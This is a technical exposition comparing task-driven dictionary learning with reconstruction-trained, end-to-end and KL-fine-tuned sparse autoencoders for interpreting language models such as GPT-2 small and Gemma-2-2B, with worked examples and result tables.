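The prediction step turned the atom away from the signal, because the code was too high and a worse match lowers it. The reconstruction step turned the atom toward the signal, which raised the prediction loss. If training continued on this one signal with the classifier fixed, the code would fall to 1 and the prediction loss to zero, but the squared reconstruction error would rise to 3.

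This damage was unnecessary, because a classifier weight of 2/3 would have given a perfect prediction with the original atom. The full algorithm also updates the weight, which would fall to 0.925 in the same step (ignoring the penalty on large weights), but it still changes the dictionary. With many signals and one shared classifier, adjusting the weights alone is usually not enough, and changing the dictionary can improve accuracy.

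### Digit classification

Mairal and colleagues tested the method on two standard collections of handwritten digits, MNIST (70,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels) and USPS (about 9,300 images of 16 by 16 pixels). For each digit, they trained a separate dictionary and classifier to distinguish it from the other nine. They also enlarged the training sets with copies of the images shifted by one pixel. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified, by the number of atoms in each dictionary.

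| | 50 atoms | 100 atoms | 200 atoms | 300 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, reconstruction only | 5.27 | 3.92 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| MNIST, supervised | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| USPS, reconstruction only | 8.02 | 6.03 | 5.13 | 4.58 |
| USPS, supervised | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

On both collections, a supervised dictionary with 50 atoms outperformed an unsupervised one with 300. Larger supervised dictionaries did somewhat better, but most of the improvement came from the labels.

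Supervision helped much less on some other tasks. One was telling small patches of paintings by Pieter Bruegel the Elder from patches of imitations. The supervised dictionary classified 54.0% of patches correctly and the unsupervised one 51.9%, with standard deviations of about two points. Another was recovering image patches from random measurements, where the target was the patch itself. With 20 measurements of each 100-pixel patch, supervision lowered the error by less than 3%, about the size of the variation between runs.

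Dictionaries for reconstruction are often overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than the signal has dimensions. Mairal and colleagues note that experiments had not shown this to be necessary for classification, where the code has to capture only what separates the classes. Their own results fit this. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so none of the MNIST dictionaries was overcomplete. USPS images have 256 pixels, and going from 200 atoms to an overcomplete 300 reduced the supervised error only from 2.88% to 2.84%. In *Multimodal Task-Driven Dictionary Learning for Image Classification* (2015), Bahrampour, Nasrabadi and colleagues extended the method to several sources of data at once, such as different views of a face. They also found that compact supervised dictionaries outperformed reconstructive ones.

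A small dictionary has a drawback for interpretability because, if a language model's features are in superposition, a dictionary containing all of them must be overcomplete. A small dictionary can be enough for a classifier, so good accuracy is weak evidence of how many of the model's features the dictionary contains.

### Mixing prediction and reconstruction

Mairal and colleagues also combined the two aims in a single objective, with a weight $\mu$ between 0 and 1:

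$$\min_{D,\,W}\; (1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}_{y,x}\big[\ell_s(y, W, \alpha^\star(x, D))\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_u(x, D)\big] + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\|W\|_F^2.$$

The term $\ell_u$ is the minimum value of the inner problem, which is the reconstruction error plus the penalties on the code. At $\mu = 1$ the dictionary depends on reconstruction alone, and at $\mu = 0$ on prediction alone. In the hand-worked example, the second component of the combined gradient is $0.5(1-\mu) - 1.5\mu$, or $0.5 - 2\mu$. The atom therefore turns away from the signal when $\mu$ is below 0.25, turns toward it when $\mu$ is above 0.25, and doesn't move when $\mu$ is 0.25, because the two effects cancel.

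The reconstruction term needs no labels, so Mairal and colleagues used it to train on unlabelled images when labels were scarce. They lowered its weight $\mu$ from 1 in steps of 0.1, with 10,000 iterations at each value. The best test errors on MNIST were 5.81% with 300 labelled images, 3.55% with 1,000 and 1.81% with 5,000. They used reconstruction to aid prediction and still measured success by classification error.

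Even with plenty of labels, training had to begin with reconstruction. The outer problem has many local solutions, and Mairal and colleagues warn that a poor starting point can lead to poor results. Reconstruction-only learning is less prone to this problem, so they used it to produce the initial dictionary. Some recent work on language models likewise starts from a reconstruction-trained SAE and then adds a downstream loss.

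### Other supervised methods

Two papers from 2008 trained dictionaries for classification, but both avoided the difficulty of differentiating an exact sparse code. In *Differentiable Sparse Coding*, Bradley and Bagnell replaced the L1 penalty with a smooth one based on the KL divergence. They point out that a tiny change in the input can select a completely different set of atoms under an L1 penalty. Their smooth penalty gives more stable codes with a few large entries, but the remaining entries are small instead of exactly zero.

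Much of the improvement came from the new penalty alone. With 50,000 training images, it reduced the MNIST error from 3.53% to 2.21% using a dictionary learned without labels. Tuning the dictionary to the labels then reduced the error to 1.30%. With 1,000 training images, the same tuning reduced the error only from 5.87% to 5.66%, because the classifier already fitted its training data perfectly, which left almost nothing for the tuning to correct.

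Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2008), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning*, kept the L1 penalty but put the label loss inside the sparse-coding problem. For each possible class, their method finds the code with the lowest total of reconstruction error, L1 penalty and label loss, then picks the class with the lowest total. A heuristic procedure gradually shifts training from reconstruction to discrimination. The error on MNIST was 1.05%, compared with 4.33% for a classifier added to a dictionary trained only for reconstruction.

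In the 2008 experiments, Mairal and colleagues also tested whether supervision had changed the dictionary or only the classifier. They discarded the trained classifiers, computed new codes by ordinary sparse coding without labels, and trained new linear classifiers on those codes. The error was still far lower than with reconstructive dictionaries, so the atoms themselves had become more useful for the task. When the task was to distinguish two textures, the reconstructive and supervised dictionaries looked quite similar, but with 30,000 training patches their error rates were 18.99% and 14.26%, respectively. Inspecting atoms one by one may therefore not reveal how much a label loss has changed a dictionary.

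Zhang and Li (2010), in *Discriminative K-SVD for Dictionary Learning in Face Recognition*, found a way to reuse K-SVD, a standard algorithm for reconstructive dictionaries. If the columns of *Y* are signals, those of *H* are their labels and those of *X* are their codes, the method minimises

$$\|Y - DX\|_F^2 + \gamma\|H - WX\|_F^2$$

with a limit on the number of nonzero entries in each code. This is the same as appending a scaled label to each signal and reconstructing the longer vector, which ordinary K-SVD can do. The disadvantage is that the training codes depend on the labels, whereas a new signal has no label to help determine its code. In task-driven learning, the code depends only on the signal both in training and in use.

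A later variant, label-consistent K-SVD, added a third term meant to give signals of the same class similar codes. Kviatkovsky, Gabel and colleagues proved in *On the Equivalence of the LC-KSVD and the D-KSVD Algorithms* that, if each class has the same number of atoms and both methods start from the same dictionary, this term only increases the weight on the labels. With *p* atoms per class and weights *a* on the extra term and *b* on the classification error, the result is identical to discriminative K-SVD with $\gamma = pa + b$. An added loss term therefore may not give the dictionary any new property, even if its description suggests one.

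### What carries over to language models

The conflict in the hand-worked example arises whenever one dictionary must serve both reconstruction and prediction, including when an SAE's training loss contains a classifier on its latents. The larger difference is that an SAE's dictionary has to be faithful to a separate language model, and the classifier is not part of that model. In digit classification, there was no separate model, and the classifier trained with the dictionary was the whole system, so a code that affected its answer was functionally relevant by construction.

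Dictionary learning had an early connection with explaining a real system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that neuroscientists in the 1990s compared sparse decompositions of natural images with the activity of cells in the visual cortex and found a surprising match. In that work, the images were the data and the neurons corresponded to the sparse factors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies SAEs to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that interpretability reverses these roles, with the model's neurons as the data to be explained and its features as the unknown factors.

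The method of finding a code also changed. Solving a separate optimisation problem for every activation does not scale to modern language models, so an SAE learns an encoder that produces the code in a single pass. The two are closely related. Liu, Chaman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Multiscale Convolutional Dictionaries for Image Reconstruction*, describe a standard iterative solver for sparse codes that cannot be negative. Starting from zero and taking one step of size 1, it computes

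$$\alpha = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x - \lambda_1),$$

which is a ReLU encoder whose weights are the atoms themselves.

For a single atom of length 1, that first step already gives the exact answer, 1.5 in the example above. Overlapping atoms need more steps. If the dictionary also contains the atom (0.6, 0.8), one step gives both atoms a code of 1.5, because it computes each code as if the other atom were absent. The exact solution gives each about 0.94. An SAE can partly correct for such overlaps by learning encoder weights that differ from its decoder directions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that when two or more features can be active at once in a space with fewer dimensions than features, no encoder of this type can recover every code, even if exact recovery is possible. *Projecting Assumptions*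 (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAE training can still be written as two nested problems. However, the inner problem only projects the encoder's linear output onto the allowed codes, such as those with at most *k* positive entries, and need not give the best sparse code.

It is unclear how much this matters for interpretation. On synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that exact sparse coding matched the true codes over 10% better than an SAE did. On GPT-2 small, however, codes from an iterative solver were no easier to interpret than an SAE's. When one language model described each latent and another used the description to predict where it was active, both methods had a median score of about 0.6. An encoder with an additional hidden layer scored 0.83. The solver was not well tuned, so exact coding might do better than this comparison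 suggests. A more powerful encoder may also compute features that the transformer does not use, and these scores would not reveal this because they measure only how well a description predicts a latent's activity.

Separate encoder weights also change which parameters a label loss updates directly. In task-driven dictionary learning, the code depends on the dictionary, so the label loss updates the atoms directly. In an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights, the loss from a classifier applied to the latents sends no gradient to the decoder. It updates the encoder, which changes when and how strongly latents activate, and the decoder directions then adapt through the reconstruction loss.

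In the hand-worked example, such an SAE could lower the code from 1.5 to 1 by changing only its encoder. With the decoder direction still at (1, 0), the reconstruction error would be (1, 1), and the next reconstruction update would turn that direction toward the signal, whereas the prediction step in task-driven learning turned the atom away from the signal. An SAE trained partly on labels can therefore keep a decoder direction that closely matches a feature of the model even though its encoder has learned to activate the latent according to the label, and checking only the decoder would miss this.

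## End-to-end training through the rest of the model

End-to-end training uses a loss on the language model's output. The gradient from this loss passes back through the model's later layers to the SAE's decoder and then its encoder, so both adapt to how the rest of the model responds. A classifier trained on the SAE's latents sends no gradient to the decoder. Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end training in May 2024, arguing that training on squared error can use up a dictionary's limited capacity on features that have little effect on the model's predictions. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

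### From the output back to the dictionary

A training step has six parts:

1. Run the model normally on a batch of texts, keeping the activation *x* at the chosen layer and the output distribution *y*.
2. Encode *x* into sparse latents *z*, and decode these into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. Put $\hat{x}$ into the residual stream in place of *x*.
4. Run the remaining layers, with their weights frozen, to get a new output distribution $\hat{y}$.
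5. Compute the KL divergence between $\hat{y}$ and *y*, and add the sparsity penalty.
6. Send the gradient back through the later layers, but update only the SAE.

Let *g* be the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the reconstruction. Ignoring the rescaling to unit length, plain gradient descent changes an active latent's decoder direction by

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i - \eta\, z_i\, g.$$

The direction now moves against *g*, rather than toward the reconstruction error *e* as it did under squared error. *g* combines the effects on the prediction at the current token and, through attention, on predictions at later tokens. If the later layers don't respond to some direction in the stream, *g* has no component along it, and errors in that direction don't affect the loss.

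Freezing the model keeps the object of study fixed. Braun and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier method by Tamkin and colleagues, who trained the model's weights together with a sparse codebook because performance was otherwise inadequate.

Braun and colleagues compared three losses. Two are the reconstruction-only loss, which they call "local" because it uses only one layer, and the end-to-end loss, both as given earlier. The third adds a term to the end-to-end loss:

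$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2.$$

The last term is downstream reconstruction. For each layer *k* after the SAE's layer *l*, it compares the normal activation $a^{(k)}$ with $\hat{a}^{(k)}$, the activation after the reconstruction is inserted. *L* is the number of layers, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the sparsity penalty and the downstream term. The loss omits the error at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop information that later layers don't use. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the downstream term may also make the SAE keep features that matter less to the output.

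### Fewer active latents for the same output

Each SAE in these experiments took as input the residual stream entering layer 2, 6 or 10, counting from zero. It began with 46,080 latents, 60 for every dimension of the stream, and was trained on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens of web text. To compare the SAE types closely at layer 6, Braun and colleagues picked one of each type with similar cross-entropy increases.

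| SAE at layer 6 | L0 | Cross-entropy increase | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

GPT-2 small's normal loss on the same kind of text was 3.139, so each SAE raised it by 4 to 5%. The purely end-to-end SAE did this with 40% as many active latents as the local one, and both end-to-end versions also had fewer live latents. At equal L0 values from 50 to 300, their cross-entropy increase was less than 45% of the local SAE's. The advantage was smaller at layer 10. For SAEs at that layer with L0 between 62 and 75, the increase was 0.202 for the local version, 0.131 for the purely end-to-end version and 0.144 for the end-to-end version with downstream reconstruction.

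Across the three layers, end-to-end training took about 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. Karvonen (2025) notes in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that it also rules out shuffling activations from different texts, because the later layers need whole sequences. Braun and colleagues doubled the local SAEs' training data and, separately, enlarged their dictionary to 100 latents per dimension, but neither use of extra compute noticeably narrowed the gap. They had also chosen the architecture and training settings to suit the local SAEs, so the comparison did not favour their own method.

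However, the baseline is now dated, because all three losses used an L1 penalty, which shrinks correct activations. A TopK baseline would probably have narrowed the gap, since Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs improved on earlier methods more in downstream loss than in squared error. But it might not have closed it, since in Karvonen's experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, adding a KL term to the reconstruction loss reduced the cross-entropy increase for TopK SAEs too.

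### Interpretability scores

An SAE could preserve the output with latents that make no sense to people. To check for this, Braun and colleagues gave about 200 latents from each SAE a standard automated interpretability score. GPT-4 Turbo described each latent from five examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used that description to predict the latent's activations on 20 strongly activating examples.

The reported scores are for local SAEs and end-to-end SAEs with downstream reconstruction. For pairs with similar L0, the average scores differed by no more than 0.03 at any layer, well within the uncertainty. For pairs with a similar cross-entropy increase, the end-to-end latents scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. In these pairs, the end-to-end SAEs had about half as many active latents as the local ones. Since the difference disappears at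 similar L0, it probably comes from greater sparsity rather than from the output loss making individual latents clearer.

These scores can't establish descriptive faithfulness. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) applied a related automated score to SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, which has learned nothing about language, and found that they could also score highly. A latent can have a good description because the text has regular patterns, even if the model hasn't learned to use them.

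### The same output by another route

The main objection to end-to-end training comes from the same experiments. At layer 6, the purely end-to-end SAE nearly matched the local SAE's cross-entropy increase, but its squared error was much larger at every later layer, so the model was reaching nearly the same predictions through quite different activations.

Part of the difference is length. This table gives the average length of the reconstruction divided by that of the original activation, at all positions except the first:

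| | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| End-to-end | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, so a vector that is too short gives the next layer almost the same input as one of the right length. The L1 penalty pushes latent values down, and the output loss does little to prevent this because normalisation cancels most of the effect.

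The shrinkage still matters because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the next layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 2. This turns the stream by about 11 degrees. If the reconstruction has length 3.1 instead, the same addition turns it by about 33 degrees, so every later layer receives a different mixture of old and new information.

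Length explains only part of the difference. Rescaling the activations before comparing them greatly improved the match for both end-to-end versions, but the overall pattern stayed the same. At layer 6, the purely end-to-end SAE also reconstructed the activation's direction worse than the local SAE.

A second problem is that purely end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different directions, and their latents activated on different tokens. The seed determines an SAE's starting weights and, in these experiments, also the sample of text. Braun and colleagues compared two dictionaries by matching each direction in the first to the most similar direction in the second. Two local SAEs learned similar directions, as did two SAEs trained with downstream reconstruction. Changing the seed made little difference to any method's L0 or cross-entropy increase.

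### Why one output allows many codes

The earlier film-review model shows how this can happen. Its answer depends only on the sum of two neurons, one copying the favourable wording *s* and the other copying the idle number *u*. For any number $\alpha$, the reconstruction

$$(\alpha s,\; \text{anything},\; (1-\alpha)s)$$

gives the same sum, so the output loss can't distinguish between different values of $\alpha$. One seed could end with a latent that points along the first coordinate and another with a latent that points along the third. The two directions are perpendicular, yet the model's answers are identical.

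The sparsity penalty can make matters worse. Suppose the latent's decoder direction is (*a*, 0, *b*), with length 1. To reproduce the sum when *s* is 1, the latent's value must be $1/(a+b)$. This value is 1 if the direction uses only the real pathway, but about 0.71 if *a* and *b* are equal. An L1 penalty therefore favours a latent that sends half the signal through the idle neuron. A TopK SAE does not create this bias, but nothing steers it toward the real pathway either.

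For real models, an approximation describes the freedom close to a perfect reconstruction. If the error $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ is small, then for a single prediction

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J^\top F J\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(y) - yy^\top,$$

where *J* records how the logits, the scores that determine the output probabilities, change with the activation. Squared error replaces the matrix $J^\top F J$ with the identity, so an error of a given length costs the same in every direction. The output loss charges for each direction according to the model's sensitivity to it, and very little where the sensitivity is close to zero. Averaging over many texts removes some of this freedom, because a direction that doesn't matter for one prediction may matter for another. The approximation also covers only small errors. In the film-review model, moving the whole signal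 to the idle neuron is a large change, and it is still free.

Karvonen gives the same explanation for why training on KL alone tends to worsen reconstruction, and found that mixing KL with squared error worked better.

SAEs trained without the output loss are also unstable across seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared reconstruction-only SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. This test was stricter than Braun and colleagues' because it paired latents one to one and counted a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same match. Smaller SAEs and SAEs trained on smaller models shared more features across seeds, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than other types. The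 local SAEs on GPT-2 small were therefore of a relatively stable type and trained on a small model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which reviewed this literature in November 2026, reports that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur across seeds, although frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be stable.

The GPT-2 comparison held the model, layer and architecture fixed, so it still shows that the output loss added instability. But the agreement between local SAEs largely disappears in larger models, so it is weak evidence that reconstruction finds one correct dictionary.

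### What downstream reconstruction repairs

In the film-review model, a downstream term would compare the values of the two neurons separately. The real values for a favourable review are 1 and 0, and only the first coordinate can produce them, so the term would remove the choice of $\alpha$. It would still leave the star rating *t* unconstrained, because nothing in the next layer depends on *t*.

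A transformer's residual stream behaves differently. The next activation is the current one plus whatever the layer adds, $a^{(l+1)} = a^{(l)} + f(a^{(l)})$, so inserting a reconstruction changes it by

$$(\hat{x} - x) + \big(f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\big).$$

The original error passes into the next layer's activation unless a change in the layer's output cancels it. Even information that no layer uses stays in the stream and counts toward the downstream loss. The third loss therefore has much of the same effect as squared error, including some pressure to reconstruct irrelevant features.

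In the experiments, the errors of the SAE with downstream reconstruction were extremely similar to the local SAE's at the later layers, and it kept most of the reduction in active latents. Its dictionary was stable across seeds and closer to the local SAE's dictionary, though a group of its directions had no close counterpart there.

The repair was only partial at the SAE's own layer. Reconstructions had about half the length of the original activations at layer 6 and about a third at layer 10. First-token activations, which are exceptionally long, kept 99% of their length at both layers, compared with 11% and 8% for the purely end-to-end SAEs. At layer 2, however, the SAE with downstream reconstruction shrank them to 14% of their length. An SAE can therefore match later activations closely without doing so at its own layer, where researchers read the latents.

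Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance in the layer 10 residual stream is almost exactly the direction of the large-norm activations at the first token. The SAE with downstream reconstruction preserved the component along this direction at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstruction) but mostly lost it at later positions (0.262). To test whether the component mattered at those positions, they replaced its value there with the value from an unrelated text. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same replacement did for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions they tried.

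This direction is a real example of the first coordinate in the earlier three-coordinate example, which had high variance but no effect on the output. The local SAE reproduced the direction faithfully and had 593 latents in a cluster pointing partly away from it, while the end-to-end SAE had two such latents. Those latents described a real property of the activations that the model hardly used, so dropping them made the dictionary more relevant without an obvious loss of descriptive faithfulness. However, the evidence is an average over web text, so it would not reveal a rare input on which the direction matters. The downstream reconstruction term also had a small weight at this layer ($\beta$ = 0.05, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6), and a larger weight might have restored the direction.

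### The Goodhart objection

Researchers used the increase in cross-entropy to judge SAEs before anyone trained SAEs on the model's output. Using it as a training target is open to the objection, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues reply that mechanistic interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

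The reply is partly right, since a dictionary that ruins the model's predictions can't be a complete account of how the model makes them. But in their own SAEs at layer 6, the local and purely end-to-end versions preserved the output equally well, and only the local one kept the later activations close to the originals. A small increase in loss is therefore evidence of both output and pathway faithfulness when an SAE is trained on reconstruction, but only of output faithfulness when it is trained on the output. Adding downstream reconstruction makes the later activations similar again, but that similarity is then also a training target, so independent evidence has to come from tests that none of the losses optimise.

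In one such test, in the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper, Braun and colleagues checked how well the reconstructions preserved subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb, on a scale where 100% is its normal preference and 0% is what remains after erasing the whole stream. No type of SAE had a consistent advantage. On sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, for example, the layer-6 SAE with downstream reconstruction scored 79%, while the local SAE with similar L0 scored 93%. But at layer 10, on sentences with a relative clause in between, the local SAE scored lowest, at 69%.

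The purely end-to-end SAEs did slightly better on average. Over all layers and sentence types, their scores at similar L0 differed from 100% by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the end-to-end SAEs with downstream reconstruction and 8.5 for the local SAEs. A few scores far from 100% account for much of the difference. The test also measures only output faithfulness, on which a purely end-to-end SAE should do well, and uses a narrower set of texts.

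In another test, the researchers kept only the latents with the largest effects on agreement and fixed the rest at their average values. At layer 6, the purely end-to-end SAE needed fewer latents to recover the model's behaviour than the other two types, which needed roughly equal numbers. The output loss seems to concentrate relevant information in fewer latents, but adding downstream reconstruction removed that benefit on this task.

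### Interventions by other researchers

If end-to-end training finds directions that matter more in the model's computation, moving an activation along them should change the output more. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this on Braun and colleagues' SAEs. On about two million tokens, they moved each layer-6 activation along the decoder direction of a latent that was inactive in that text. They increased the distance in steps, up to slightly more than the typical distance between two real activations.

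For SAEs with L0 of about 30, the purely end-to-end directions changed the output least. At short distances, the local directions had more effect than those trained with downstream reconstruction, but the difference shrank at longer distances. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the space, so that fewer lie where activations normally vary. They add that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs then explain more performance. Introducing a feature where it doesn't belong also differs from changing one that the model is using. Still, the result is evidence against the expectation that training on the output yields directions to which the unmodified model is especially sensitive.

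Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used a test closer to descriptive faithfulness, asking whether latents could separate a city's country from its continent. If some latents carry the country, then replacing their values for Toronto with their values for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan without changing its answer about the continent. For each SAE, they trained a mask to select the best latents to swap, using 40 cities that GPT-2 small knew. The score averages the success rates for changing one fact and preserving the other.

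The table gives the scores for the stream entering layer 6, with country and continent as the respective targets. Neurons serve as a baseline. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns directions from the interventions, shows what a linear method can achieve.

| | Changing the country | Changing the continent |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 73 | 72 |
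| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 70 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's local SAE | 64 | 62 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 44 | 40 |
| End-to-end | 44 | 39 |

The unmodified model would score at least 50, because it would preserve one fact perfectly. The end-to-end SAEs scored lower, partly because their reconstructions damaged the model's knowledge before any swap. At layer 2 they did better than Bloom's SAE but scored well below neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger found no evidence that end-to-end training helped separate the two facts. The other SAEs came from different groups and had different architectures and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

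The same experiments illustrate how an average over web text can hide failures on specific questions. Braun and colleagues' layer-2 SAEs with downstream reconstruction raised cross-entropy by no more than 0.039. Yet when Chaudhary and Geiger put such an SAE's reconstructions into the model, it answered only 1% of the country questions and none of the continent questions correctly. The set-up may be partly responsible, because the test changed the stream only at the city's name, whereas training had replaced every position together. At layer 6, the SAE with downstream reconstruction did better, retaining 84% and 76% of the two kinds of knowledge. This was comparable to Bloom's 77% and 86%, despite a reconstruction error more than twice as large. Chaudhary and Geiger count this as weak evidence that the output loss helps preserve the model's abilities.

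### Results on a larger model

Huang, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), trained SAEs with a KL loss on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. They wanted to know why a related method of theirs stopped improving with more data. They compared SAEs trained on squared error with SAEs trained on KL, using the model's predictions either for the same tokens the SAE had encoded or for the tokens that followed. Each SAE encoded the middle 16 tokens of a 48-token passage.

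They measured how well descriptions predicted the activity of 400 randomly chosen latents. They also measured coverage by checking whether any single latent could identify an attribute of the user, such as marital status. The KL-trained SAEs levelled off as training data increased, and their coverage declined. Raising the number of active latents from 16 to 50 helped the squared-error SAEs substantially, but helped the KL-trained ones less.

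The smaller gain from extra latents is consistent with the efficiency result on GPT-2, since an SAE trained on the output can capture what the output depends on with few active latents. Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL objective may be too "easy", providing little training signal once the output is nearly right. If so, an SAE that uses fewer active latents can miss features that matter for interpretation. For example, a latent for a user's marital status may not affect the next few tokens of a passage, so training on the output loss would do little to preserve it, even though someone studying what the model infers about its users would want to find it.

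## Adding the output loss only at the end of training

An SAE can also be trained mainly on reconstruction, with the output loss added only briefly at the end. In 2025, Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and added a KL term for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5 to 10% of a typical training run. This removed 20 to 50% of the increase in cross-entropy, about as much as using both losses from the start.

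### Balancing the two losses

Let *S* be the squared error on a batch and *K* the KL divergence. The loss in the final stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S + \alpha K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{S}{K},$$

with a tiny constant added to *K* to avoid division by zero. Karvonen recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch. *S* was between 50 and 1,000 times as large as *K*, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised, so a fixed weight that suits one SAE could be far off for another.

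Training has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise $\alpha K$ would simply equal *S*, and the KL term would have no effect. With $\alpha$ constant, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{S}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla S}{S} + \frac{\nabla K}{K}\right),$$

so a 1% reduction in KL counts as much as a 1% reduction in squared error, however small the KL already is.

Suppose a batch has *S* = 200 and *K* = 0.4. Then $\alpha$ is 500 and the loss is (200 + 200)/2 = 200, the same as the squared error alone. An update that lowers *K* by 10% to 0.36 but raises *S* by 5% to 210 gives a loss of (210 + 180)/2 = 195. Training therefore favours this update, although it would increase the loss in reconstruction-only training. If the next batch has *S* = 150 and *K* = 0.6, $\alpha$ falls to 250 and the loss starts at 150.

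Because the total loss stays at the scale of the squared error, a ReLU SAE can keep the sparsity penalty chosen for the earlier stage. In practice, L0 still drifted somewhat, so Karvonen raised or lowered the penalty by 0.1% at each step to hold L0 near its target.

Fine-tuning on KL alone gave almost the same validation loss as fine-tuning on KL and reconstruction error together, but a much larger squared error. Keeping the reconstruction term therefore barely reduces output faithfulness. Karvonen compares against "end-to-end" SAEs that also use both terms, but for the whole of training. Unlike these, the 2024 versions by Braun and colleagues left out the error at the SAE's own layer.

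### Results and cost

For the main comparison, Karvonen trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The fine-tuned SAEs used only squared error for the first 475 million tokens, then added the output loss for the last 25 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs had 65,000 latents, with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active at once. Fine-tuning generally matched or beat end-to-end training when 40 or more latents were active. It also did slightly better than end-to-end training on Pythia-160M, in an SAE with 16,000 latents and 80 active.

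With only 20 active latents, fine-tuning did worse than end-to-end training and had not converged, so SAEs this sparse may need a longer final stage or a different learning rate. With 160 active latents, an SAE trained on squared error alone did about as well as the end-to-end one, though the short final stage still improved it somewhat. Karvonen speculates that squared error is an easier objective and is enough when many latents can be active.

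Fine-tuning took about half as long as end-to-end training. The saving can be much larger in ordinary use, because reconstruction-only training can stop running the language model at the SAE's layer and use the same activations for several SAEs. The KL loss needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which Karvonen counts as four times the compute of one forward pass. Running the full model instead of stopping at a middle layer doubles that, and repeating the work for each of six SAEs multiplies it by six, so collecting activations could take up to 48 times as much compute.

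### Lower cross-entropy is not always a closer match

Karvonen reports the improvement in cross-entropy, which compares the model's predictions with the actual text, whereas KL divergence compares them with the original model's predictions. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. If inserting the reconstruction raises this to 0.7, cross-entropy on that token falls by 0.15, but KL divergence rises from 0 to about 0.02.

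*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu et al., 2026) found a large effect of this kind in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, the method selects the layer whose activation contributes most to the next-token prediction, then trains one SAE on the selected activations. Inserting the reconstructions lowered cross-entropy to 0.20 below that of the unmodified model. Zeng and colleagues then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder with an added KL term. KL fell from 495 to 98 on the paper's scale, but cross-entropy rose to 0.07 above that of the unmodified model.

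This fine-tuning raised the SAE's cross-entropy but made the output more faithful. Before fine-tuning, the SAE gave better predictions than the unmodified model, which Zeng and colleagues regard as a benefit of filtering out components irrelevant to the prediction. That difference is an error if the SAE is meant to explain the model. Karvonen's method trains on KL, so its lower cross-entropy probably does reflect a closer match to the model.

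### What the final stage corrects

To learn what kind of error fine-tuning removes, Karvonen restricted it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. Even a rank-2 change to the SAE achieved more than half the gain of full fine-tuning.

A rank-2 change to the decoder is severely restricted. For an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, the decoder contains about 151 million weights, but a rank-2 change has only about 136,000 adjustable numbers. The changes to all the decoder directions also lie in the same two-dimensional plane, so they can't correct thousands of features separately. Much of the error must therefore be shared across latents.

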